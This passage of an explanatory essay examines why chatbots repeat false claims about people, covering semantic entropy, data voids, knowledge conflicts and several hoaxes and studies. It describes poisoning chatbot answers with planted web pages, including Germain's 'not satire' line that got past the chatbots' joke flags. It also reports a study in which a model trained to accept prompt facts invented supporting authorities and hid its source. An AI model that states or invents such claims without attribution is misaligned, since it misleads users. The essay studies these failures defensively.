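Brzezinka's five-answer test was of this kind, and it predicted wrong answers fairly well. But a model can be wrong in the same way every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

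### When every sample starts from the same claim

A false claim in the prompt can produce the same consistency even when the training text contains no misconception. Suppose the user writes that Halvacre tests drinking water and won the 2011 prize, and the chatbot then answers three questions ten times each. The answers in this table are invented, and all are false.

| Question | Ten toy answers | Semantic entropy |
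|---|---|---|
| Did she win the 2011 prize? | "Yes" ten times | 0 |
| What was her winning work about? | Water quality nine times, polymers once | 0.33 |
| Who presented the prize? | Five names, given 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times | 1.47 |

The test would flag the presenter's name, because nothing in the prompt points to one name. It would probably miss the topic, which the model can predict from her job. It would also miss the prize, because every sample starts from a text that already contains it. A reader who took low entropy as a sign of truth would therefore delete the presenter's name but keep the false prize.

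There is some evidence that this happens outside toy examples. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models data about city neighbourhoods and asked some questions with false premises, such as that an area was calm and spacious. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 14B adopted that premise about a Paris neighbourhood in most of its repeated runs, so comparing the runs would have made the falsehood look well supported. However, the questions were about places, not people, and the models could have used the data to reject the premise.

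Chakrabarti's data show a similar pattern for falsehoods that a model produces itself. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as numerous, so semantic entropy was the weakest signal of error where most of the errors were. The model's uncertainty jumped at the first false claim and fell by half within a single token, which fits the idea that the model makes a close choice and then continues as if the matter were settled.

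Neither experiment measured semantic entropy after planting a false claim about a person, so how badly the test fails in that case is unknown. If half of a model's samples expressed doubt about the prize, the test could detect the inconsistency.

Rewording the question doesn't necessarily help. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divide confident errors into two kinds. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording that adds no information gets the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. They found that about ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors. But any faithful rewording of "What did Halvacre win the 2011 prize for?" still includes the claim that she won it.

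They also tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers that already expressed uncertainty, and they had particular trouble with confabulations. So these methods are most likely to miss answers like an invented biography that never hedges.

Another approach is to have a second model score the details in order. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) did this for biographies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 682 people. GPT-4o rated its confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones were correct, and the researchers multiplied the ratings. In a hypothetical example, the prize might get 0.05 and the ceremony 0.9, since prizes usually come with ceremonies. The product is 0.045, so the low rating for the prize also lowers the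 score of every detail that depends on it.

They then used biographies whose errors they already knew to set a minimum score, and kept only drafts that reached it. This met their accuracy targets, but for people the model knew poorly, it could reach a high target only by abstaining. The ratings also treat the user's prompt as true, so if the user supplied Halvacre's prize, the scorer might never check it.

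A simpler check is to start a new conversation without the claim. If a user asks only who Berit Halvacre is and the chatbot mentions the 2011 prize, the claim at least came from somewhere other than the user. If the chatbot doesn't mention it, the earlier biography was probably repeating what the user had typed. The prize could still be real, since the model may never have learned about it.

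## When a single web page is the only source

If a chatbot mentions Berit Halvacre's prize in a new conversation before anyone brings it up, it has probably found the claim on the web. The model has learned almost nothing about her, and a guess would rarely name the same prize and year.

### From question to summary

A chatbot with web search usually turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. The model then writes its answer from the top few pages, often linking to them.

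Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, point out that older retrieval systems mostly drew on small, vetted databases, whereas a web assistant has to handle whatever the search returns. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews, some users got advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently taken from joke posts on Reddit and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

Ranking puts the page that best matches a query first, even if it is a poor source or the only one. Thousands of pages about Einstein compete for the top few places, so a joke about him is unlikely to reach the chatbot's context. But in a search for "Berit Halvacre 2011 chemistry prize", her employer's staff page matches only her name, and the prize-giver's list matches only the prize. The page that credits her with winning is the best match, and nobody has published a page denying it.

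Researchers call this kind of gap a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and he and the researcher danah boyd developed it in a report for the institute Data & Society. They used it for search terms with little or no relevant material, or only bad material, and they worried that people with a message to spread would fill the gap first. They were writing about ordinary search engines, which show how few results there are and which sites they come from, whereas a chatbot's summary can hide both.

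### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void, as he recounts in Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a search-ranking specialist, had told him that a post on one's own website could be enough to change chatbots' answers. So he published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. This took him about 20 minutes, according to The Donut's newsletter item *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

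The article described competitive hot-dog eating as a popular hobby among technology reporters. It ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Germain put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, and also listed some real journalists, with their permission, and some invented ones. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, so one page could easily dominate it.

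Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo reports that Gemini copied the text almost word for word. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat it. Landymore credits Claude for this in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, but Gizmodo says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page.

The chatbots sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke. Germain then added a line stating that it was not satire, and Landymore reports that this seemed to work. If so, the chatbots flagged the claim as odd but then accepted the author's own assurance that it was serious, which would be unlikely to persuade a person who suspected a joke.

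Germain also made up a list of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, with names and police departments. This was closer to a false biography, because his page was the only possible source on these people. During the interview, presenter Kendra Pierre-Louis searched Google for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping. AI Overviews described two officers who don't exist: Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents, and a Miami officer nicknamed "The Spinner".

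### What changed after the publicity

The answers about hot dogs changed after the BBC published Germain's story. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most, AI Overviews answered that no prominent ones were known for it. When prodded, it mentioned a case of misinformation, which it called a "recent study", but did not name Germain. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of four famous technology journalists, led by Kara Swisher. After more questions, it named Germain, called the claim fake and linked to his page and to later posts about the experiment.

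Gizmodo infers that the companies had noticed the hoax. They may have, but the answers could also have changed even if nobody had changed the products, because a search on the topic now returned articles explaining the hoax. The example of the hula-hooping officers fits this second explanation, since Google was still repeating that page when Pierre-Louis checked, after the BBC story had come out. The Donut reported on 24 February that the hot-dog trick still worked on AI Overviews too. The answer may have depended on the day or the wording of the question.

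Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest in Paris. Germain says the chatbot still named him as the champion, though he forgets whether it was Google's or ChatGPT. He thinks this was mainly because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make it easier to find. Her attempt also didn't strictly repeat his, because he had written about a subject that no other page covered, and his claim was already online when she tried.

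Google has since changed its spam policies, which by June 2026 covered attempts to manipulate AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why this is difficult to enforce at the source. In October, Google's John Mueller said that the company's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). But these measures target pages that people write to manipulate the results, so a local historian who honestly believes that Halvacre won the prize breaks no rule by saying so online.

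### What one demonstration can establish

Germain's experiment is good evidence about where the claim came from. No model would guess at a South Dakota championship that he had only just invented, and companies don't retrain their main models overnight, so the chatbots must have retrieved his page or something based on it. (Gizmodo writes of companies feeding freshly scraped pages into the model, which blurs retrieval with training.)

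The experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens, because it had no controls and covered only two silly topics. A fuller version would ask each chatbot the same questions many times before and after the page went up, record whether the chatbot searched, and vary the website and the plausibility of the claim. Without a record of searches, nobody can tell whether Claude rejected the page or never retrieved it. A dull claim like Halvacre's prize might well spread more easily than the hot dog claim did, since nothing about it suggests a joke.

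### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had already run a slower test of the same kind. Her team invented bixonimania, a skin condition that people supposedly get from staring at screens and rubbing their eyes. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts appeared on Medium on 15 March 2024, and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) followed on the academic network SciProfiles on 26 April and 6 May.

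The team planted many clues that the disease was fake. In *Nature*'s *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, Osmanovic Thunström says that no eye condition would be called a mania, which is a psychiatric term. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, was fictitious, as were his employer, Asteria Horizon University, and its home, Nova City in California. His photograph was AI-generated. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. According to The Slop's *Researchers Invented Fake Disease AI Believed Every Word*, a post on a small news site, one paragraph stated that the entire paper was made up.

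Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. The Slop reports that major chatbots were diagnosing people within weeks, and quotes Microsoft's Copilot as calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT might suggest the condition to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, apparently as late as 2025. In one respect this is worse than the hot-dog answers, because the user hadn't asked about the disease.

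Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the hoax preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), a post on a conservative blog. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that an inquiry from *Nature* led to the paper's retraction. The preprints have also been removed, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Until the retraction, a chatbot could have found what looked like independent support for bixonimania in a medical journal, although the claim originated with one team in Gothenburg.

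A viral thread about the hoax falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traces the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

AI Central also claims that the preprints entered the models' training data. That is possible, but the earliest answers more likely came from retrieval, because Copilot can search the web and developers seldom train and release a model within weeks of a page appearing. The answers from 2025 could have come from either, since some models had by then been trained on text from after March 2024. Li and Shi found that models learn almost nothing they can state about a person whose name appears once in a list. That is some reason to doubt that a handful of pages was enough, though a paper about a disease gives a model much more to learn from than a list of names.

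To tell whether a chatbot found bixonimania through search or learned about it in training, researchers could ask a model about it with search turned off, or compare models whose training data ended before and after 15 March 2024. Taking down a page that makes a false claim stops chatbots from retrieving it once search engines have dropped their copies, but doesn't affect a model that has already learned the claim.

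### Measuring trust in bad sources

In August 2025, Ahdritz and Kleiman published the Synthetic Media Literacy Test, or SMeL Test, to measure how often a model will rely on a bad source, something neither hoax shows. They invented 200 each of US government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could have learned anything about them.

GPT-4o then wrote documents about these subjects in the styles of seven sources. From most to least trustworthy, these were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fanfiction.net and "Unknown", a label for rambling, conspiratorial texts with no named author. In one example, a disability institute's annual budget is $11 billion in the encyclopedia article. In the fan fiction, a mother waiting for help with her son's care recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

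Each document carried a web address, and the researchers added irrelevant web pages, as a real search might. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources and set them three tasks:

- Answer a question when only an untrustworthy document contains the answer. The model should reply that it doesn't know.
- Answer a question when a reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable figure.
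- Write a factual summary from a reliable document and an unreliable one, each with a fact that the other lacks. The model should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows how often five models failed when the bad source was an "Unknown" document. In the last two columns, the reliable document imitated *Britannica*.

| Model | Bad source alone | Better source contradicts it | Summary of both |
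|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

When the bad source was the only one, four of the five models used its answer more than 90 per cent of the time, whether it was an "Unknown" text, a 4chan post or fan fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 37 per cent of the 4chan posts and 71 per cent of the fan fiction. Most models did far better when a better source contradicted the bad one, so they could evidently tell the sources apart, and they ranked them sensibly when asked. But to reject the only figure in its context, a model must answer "I don't know", which models generally tend to avoid.

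The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, because in the second task a model that chose between the two figures at random would fail half the time, and "I don't know" counted as a failure. When a *New York Times* article contradicted a Reddit post, Llama 3.3 70B failed 46 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

The summary task most resembles a search that finds Halvacre's staff page and a prankster's blog. The staff page is reliable, but it doesn't mention the prize, so it can't contradict a false claim about it. In this situation o3 failed 42 per cent of the time, although it almost never failed when *Britannica* gave a conflicting figure. Facts from Reddit posts appeared even more often, in 57 to 87 per cent of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, depending on the model and the reliable source. Ahdritz and Kleiman would probably put Germain's personal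 website in the same group as Reddit, which they call potentially trustworthy but likely to host jokes.

Gemini used a fan fiction story as a source for one of its summaries. It wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should perhaps use the document only if another source backed it up. No other source did, but a draft then mentioned grants in general terms, and the final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

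The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles on the same events, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They inserted conflicting versions of a small invented detail about a person into each pair. For example, Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt in one article and a pink one in the other. Gemini answered that it didn't know which was right, although it also described Reuters as the more trustworthy source. Llama failed on 43 per cent of these questions, GPT-4o on 29 per cent and Gemini on 24 per cent. Most of Gemini's failures (22 per cent of the questions) were refusals to choose, which do less harm to the person than a false answer.

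Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models did much better in all three tasks, but their table supports this only for contradictions. When the bad source was the only one, o3 and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o, and in the summaries they did worse. The larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were not consistently better than the smaller ones either. The researchers suggest that pre-training is partly responsible, because the training documents have no source labels and those on the same subject seldom appear together.

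The test has other limits. A model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score on the first task but fail the second. In the summary task, a sentence like "a fan-fiction story mentions a grant programme" would apparently count as a failure, even though a careful writer might include it. The models sometimes treated the documents as possibly fictional, and they never had more than two relevant ones to compare. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

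### What a citation shows

A chatbot that repeats a claim from a single page will often link to that page, so a reader can check where the claim came from. To judge whether the claim is true, the reader also needs to know how the page's author could have learned it.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after reading the page = odds before × (chance of such a page if she won ÷ chance of such a page if she didn't)

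Suppose the country has 10,000 chemists, so the odds that Halvacre won in 2011 start at about 1 to 10,000, and that a real winner would have a one-in-two chance of a mention on a local history site. If one in 100,000 chemists who didn't win has a page wrongly crediting her with the prize, such a page is 50,000 times as likely for a winner as for a non-winner, and the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour. If false pages are a hundred times as common, the odds are about 20 to 1 against, even though the citation would look the same.

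These made-up numbers also show why it is often reasonable to trust a single page. Few people publish falsehoods about water chemists. Halvacre's job may appear only on her employer's website, so a chatbot that rejected every claim with a single source would reject it.

A web page is much less likely to be accurate when its author has something to gain. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first, though those citations may be accurate.

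Germain says that a claim sometimes doesn't appear at all on the page linked as its source. Landymore describes a Minnesota solar company that sued Google after AI Overviews falsely stated, with bogus citations, that regulators were investigating it. Many readers will never notice, because they won't open the link. A study that Landymore mentions found that people were 58 per cent less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it. Someone who did follow the link to the local history site could at least see whether its author gives any source for Halvacre's prize.

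## When a claim contradicts what the model has learned

A model has probably learned nothing that contradicts a false page about Berit Halvacre's prize. For a well-known person like Einstein, the training text states the birthplace many times, so when a page in the context names the wrong city, the model has two conflicting answers.

### A toy calculation

A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers, with scores f for the false one and t for the true one, the probability of the false answer is

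P(false) = eᶠ / (eᶠ + eᵗ)

Suppose a user asks where someone was born, and a page in the context names the wrong town. In this toy example with invented numbers, the page adds 4 to the false answer's score, whoever the person is. Learned memory gives the true answer a score of 6 for a famous person and 0.5 for an obscure one.

| Person | Score of true answer | Score of false answer | P(false) without the page | P(false) with the page |
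|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 6 | 4 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Obscure | 0.5 | 4 | 38% | 97% |

The page makes the model somewhat less likely to answer correctly about the famous person and almost certain to answer wrongly about the obscure one. Without the page, the model's most likely answer is correct for both people, so a test that checked only that answer would count both birthplaces as known.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so a sufficiently convincing page can lead the model to a false answer even about a famous person. If the page added 8 instead of 4, the false answer would rise to 88 per cent.

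This example simplifies how real models work. They can also answer "I don't know", and memory and context don't contribute independently to the answer. In Gemma 2, for instance, the signal for an unfamiliar name also weakens the attention that recall depends on.

### Measuring how easily an answer moves

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures of this competition. Persuasion is how far one context moves the model's answers:

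persuasion(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here q is a question about a particular person, c is a context, and a runs over the possible answers. The formula compares the model's probabilities for those answers after reading the context with its average probabilities across contexts. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

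Susceptibility describes the question instead of the context. It is the average persuasion of all the contexts the model might receive, weighted by how likely each one is:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference on the right is the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much an observer's uncertainty about the answer falls when they learn which context the model received. Suppose that in the toy example half of the pages add 4 to the false birthplace and half add 4 to the true one. Susceptibility is then 0.04 for the famous person and 0.60 for the obscure one, out of a maximum of 0.69 with two answers.

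Du and colleagues tested whether familiar names are less susceptible, using 122 relations, such as a country's official language, from the YAGO database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real names, had GPT-4 invent 50 more, and wrote 600 short contexts. They used six Pythia models, which are research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and no post-training.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about familiar names were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the question was open, and for 61 when it was yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Familiarity seems to protect an answer, but the test detected no protection for 40 to 50 per cent of the relations. Du and colleagues suspect that the model had learned little about many of the real names in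 those relations.

They also counted how often each name appeared near its answer in the training text. The correlation with susceptibility was weak (−0.23), but the highest susceptibility scores fell steadily as the count rose. Rarely mentioned names had scores across the whole range. A low score doesn't show that the model knows the answer, since a model that gave the same wrong birthplace whatever it read would also score low.

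Persuasion scores have a similar limitation, because they measure how much a context shifts the model, not whether the model agrees with it. A page that makes the model surer of the right answer also counts as persuasive. The researchers compared contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The first group had significantly higher persuasion scores for only 59 per cent of relations with open questions and 34 per cent with yes-or-no questions.

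### Why early studies disagreed

Earlier experiments on the same competition reached very different conclusions. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Their measure was the memorisation ratio:

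M = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

The models were versions of Google's T5 with up to 11 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent in the smallest model to at least 50 per cent in the largest. On these questions, the models also accepted a famous person as the substitute more often than an obscure one, so a passage that named Halvacre as a prizewinner might have had less effect than one that named Einstein.

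*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models mostly kept their own answer when a passage had one name swapped, but were highly receptive to a false answer when ChatGPT wrote a whole new passage around it. A swapped name is easy to spot when, for example, the passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A new passage can add false evidence, such as a government website that lists the town of Néma as the French capital. An ordinary false web page is much more like the new passage, because its author usually writes the rest of the page to fit the claim.

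In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a document, then with one that was either correct or altered. The table gives the results for questions where either the model or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: took the document's wrong answer | Model wrong: took the document's right answer |
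|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer. All six models are now old, but the last column shows why a developer can't simply train a model to ignore documents that disagree with it. Claude Opus resisted wrong documents far better than GPT-4o did and accepted right ones just as often, so a gain in one ability doesn't require an equal loss in the other.

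The less probability a model had given its own answer, the more often it switched to the document's. It was also less likely to switch if the document's answer was far from its own. For example, GPT-4o answered that a US congressman became a committee chairman in 1975 (the correct year is 1976). It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899. In another test, it accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The hardest false claims to reject are therefore those that are only slightly wrong, such as a birthday that is a year off or a job at the wrong university.

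Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their set-ups. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on passages from a search system, which didn't always contain the answer. The worse those passages were, the more the models relied on memory afterwards. This reliance came largely from the training, since adding altered passages to it cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

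Coherence can't explain everything, because many of the ClashEval documents also had just one detail changed, and models still often accepted it. The questions may be part of the reason. One asks for the year of a census that found 35 people in an Iranian village, and few models can have a firm memory of that. Xie and colleagues kept an answer only if the model repeated it when shown its own account of the facts as evidence. Wu and colleagues required only that the answer be correct, so it could have been weakly held or a lucky guess.

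### How the task changes the answer

Most of this work tested one task, answering a question from a passage, where following the passage is usually right. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the conflicting facts the same and changed the instructions, telling a model to copy a sentence from the passage, to answer only from the passage, or to answer only from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction.

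The researchers first identified the answer each model consistently favoured, then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model's answer was that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

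A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.2, from December 2025. When the model had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 per cent with one that plausibly contradicted it and 71.8 per cent with an absurd contradiction. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Conflict made little difference when the task was just to copy a sentence.

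The 33.7 per cent shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to answer from memory when told to. It wasn't necessarily giving up a true answer for a false one, because the plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers. Still, GPT-5.2 is a recent commercial model, and the result suggests that a user who pastes in a profile of someone and asks the chatbot to ignore it will often get an answer based on the profile anyway.

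Sun and colleagues also tried to make the passages more influential. Adding an explanation of why a passage disagreed with the model's answer made the model rely more on the passage, which improved its answers when the task called for the passage but worsened them when the task called for memory. Repeating the passage worked about as well or better on the passage-only task and did less harm to answers from memory. A claim that appears several times on one page might well gain influence the same way, although the repetition adds no evidence.

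The same conflict can affect the models researchers use as graders. In one of the paper's examples, a reply accurately repeats a passage of dangerous dental advice, including motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was false, though it should have marked it correct for matching the reference answer. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between humans. A model grader might also mark a faithful summary as an error when the source document is wrong.

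### Consistent answers that collapse

Misleading context can make a model abandon a correct answer that it otherwise gives every time. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then switched to Jacob Palis after other agents in the conversation agreed on him.

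Checks that ask a question repeatedly and trust stable answers can miss this problem. Semantic entropy was zero or nearly zero for all 995 facts without the misleading context. The toy calculation shows how a stable answer can still be overturned. A model that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time will often give it 30 times in a row, even though the true answer's score is only about 4.6 above the false one's. A page that adds 6 to the false answer's score would make it more likely than the true one.

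Xu and colleagues propose testing the facts around an answer as well. Their score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is how often the model gets the main question right and p₁ to pₘ are how often it gets m related questions right. For Viana, these might cover the rest of his career. If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets each related question right half the time, the score is 0.5.

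They built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each, and kept those that a model had answered perfectly. Misleading remarks from another agent cut accuracy in every group, but less when the score was high. For Qwen3, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35 per cent of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 per cent with the lowest. Two other models showed similar gaps. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 11.3 and 22.6 points respectively, and was also more likely to abstain on the low-scoring facts.

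Related knowledge therefore helps, but even the best-supported facts were still far from safe. It isn't clear that the related facts themselves protect the main answer, because a model that can describe Viana's career has probably also learned from more text about him, and more text alone could make that answer firmer. Xu and colleagues do offer some evidence that structure matters, since a training method designed to keep answers stable across contexts made newly learned facts about 30 per cent less brittle.

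Either way, private people score low on this measure. A model may have learned Halvacre's employer from the staff page, but it would have few related facts about her.

### Training a model to accept false facts

How much a model defers to its context also depends on its training, as the T5 experiments showed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to maximize that deference. They wanted a tool for safety tests, which sometimes require a model to act as if a staged situation were real.

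They generated about ten thousand false facts and, for each, 200 to 500 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then trained models, mainly the small Qwen3-8B, to produce these documents when the fact appeared in a marked slot in the prompt. After training, they put new false facts in the slot and asked the models questions.

The main measure, called the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When the original model's replies acted on a fact, they almost always attributed it to the prompt, as a careful researcher would with an unverified claim, so the low starting rate doesn't mean that they rejected the facts. Much of the increase came from the loss of this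 attribution.

The trained model also added to the facts it was given. In one pair of replies, it invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. Readers could not have told from the replies that the false fact came only from a line in the prompt.

Memory still had some effect. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up the false fact more often than models fine-tuned on documents about that one fact. It was also more likely to cite the prompt for events dated after its training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model having learned nothing about those events. A model would also have learned nothing about Halvacre's prize, but it's unclear whether a trained model would treat an obscure old event like a recent one.

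The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words as it answered. When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model's activity translated into words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, such words appeared no more often than for true facts. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to hide its source, although the test only looks for certain words. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the belief rate of 0.86 may overstate how well the training works on other falsehoods. The rate was lower on two public sets of false facts.

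### When the training text disagrees with itself

A model's training text may contain two biographies of the same person that disagree. If so, the model may have learned competing claims about that person before any page enters its context.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested which of two conflicting biographies a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two incompatible birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. They wrote up one set of facts in one style and the other in a different style, with five versions of each, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on all of them. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from one style, where 50 per cent means no preference.

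The newspaper version beat the version written like a novel 63.9 per cent of the time, and the version written like a social media post 60.7 per cent. Correct spelling beat poor spelling 59.5 per cent of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. The preference was strongest for birth dates, where the newspaper version beat the novel version in 80.1 per cent of cases. The newspaper version also won when the researchers phrased the test sentence like a novel, so the preference didn't depend on that sentence's style.

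Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with other text. To test this, they began each biography with the name of a made-up newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added more biographies that mostly supported the first group's version. For the others, the model saw only one biography from each group, so neither version had more support. After training, the model favoured the first group's version for these people too.

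Li and colleagues could undo the original preference for the newspaper in the same way. When additional biographies supported the newspaper and the novel equally, the preference disappeared, and when nine out of ten supported the novel, it reversed. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create such preferences during fine-tuning. It is less certain that agreement created the preferences LLaMA2 already had, because they did not repeat the experiment in pre-training.

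If a newspaper wrongly reported that Halvacre worked at a university and her own badly spelled blog named her real employer, the newspaper's claim would have a modest advantage. Copying could increase that advantage. The experiment counted how many biographies agreed and had no way to discount those that repeated each other, so a mistake copied by ten websites would presumably look like a majority.

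### Inside a model with two memories

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what happens inside a model when two such memories conflict. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each, which disagreed about a university or an employer, and another 1,000 with one biography each. They trained four small models on all these biographies: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

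The researchers then gave the models unfinished sentences, such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate through the middle of the network in both the clean copy and the copy with conflicting memories. From layer 40, it kept falling towards zero in the clean copy but rose in the other as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

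To find out which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers tried to switch its answer from one biography's version to the other's, focusing on attention heads. One method, JUICE, runs the model twice and amplifies the heads that contribute most to the wanted answer. Another replaces the activity of the heads behind the unwanted answer with activity from the clean copy. The table shows how often each method switched the answer when they targeted 30 heads. For comparison, they used DynamicQA, a set of real-world facts that includes disputed and changing ones.

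| Model | Amplifying, invented people | Amplifying, real-world facts | Replacing, invented people | Replacing, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
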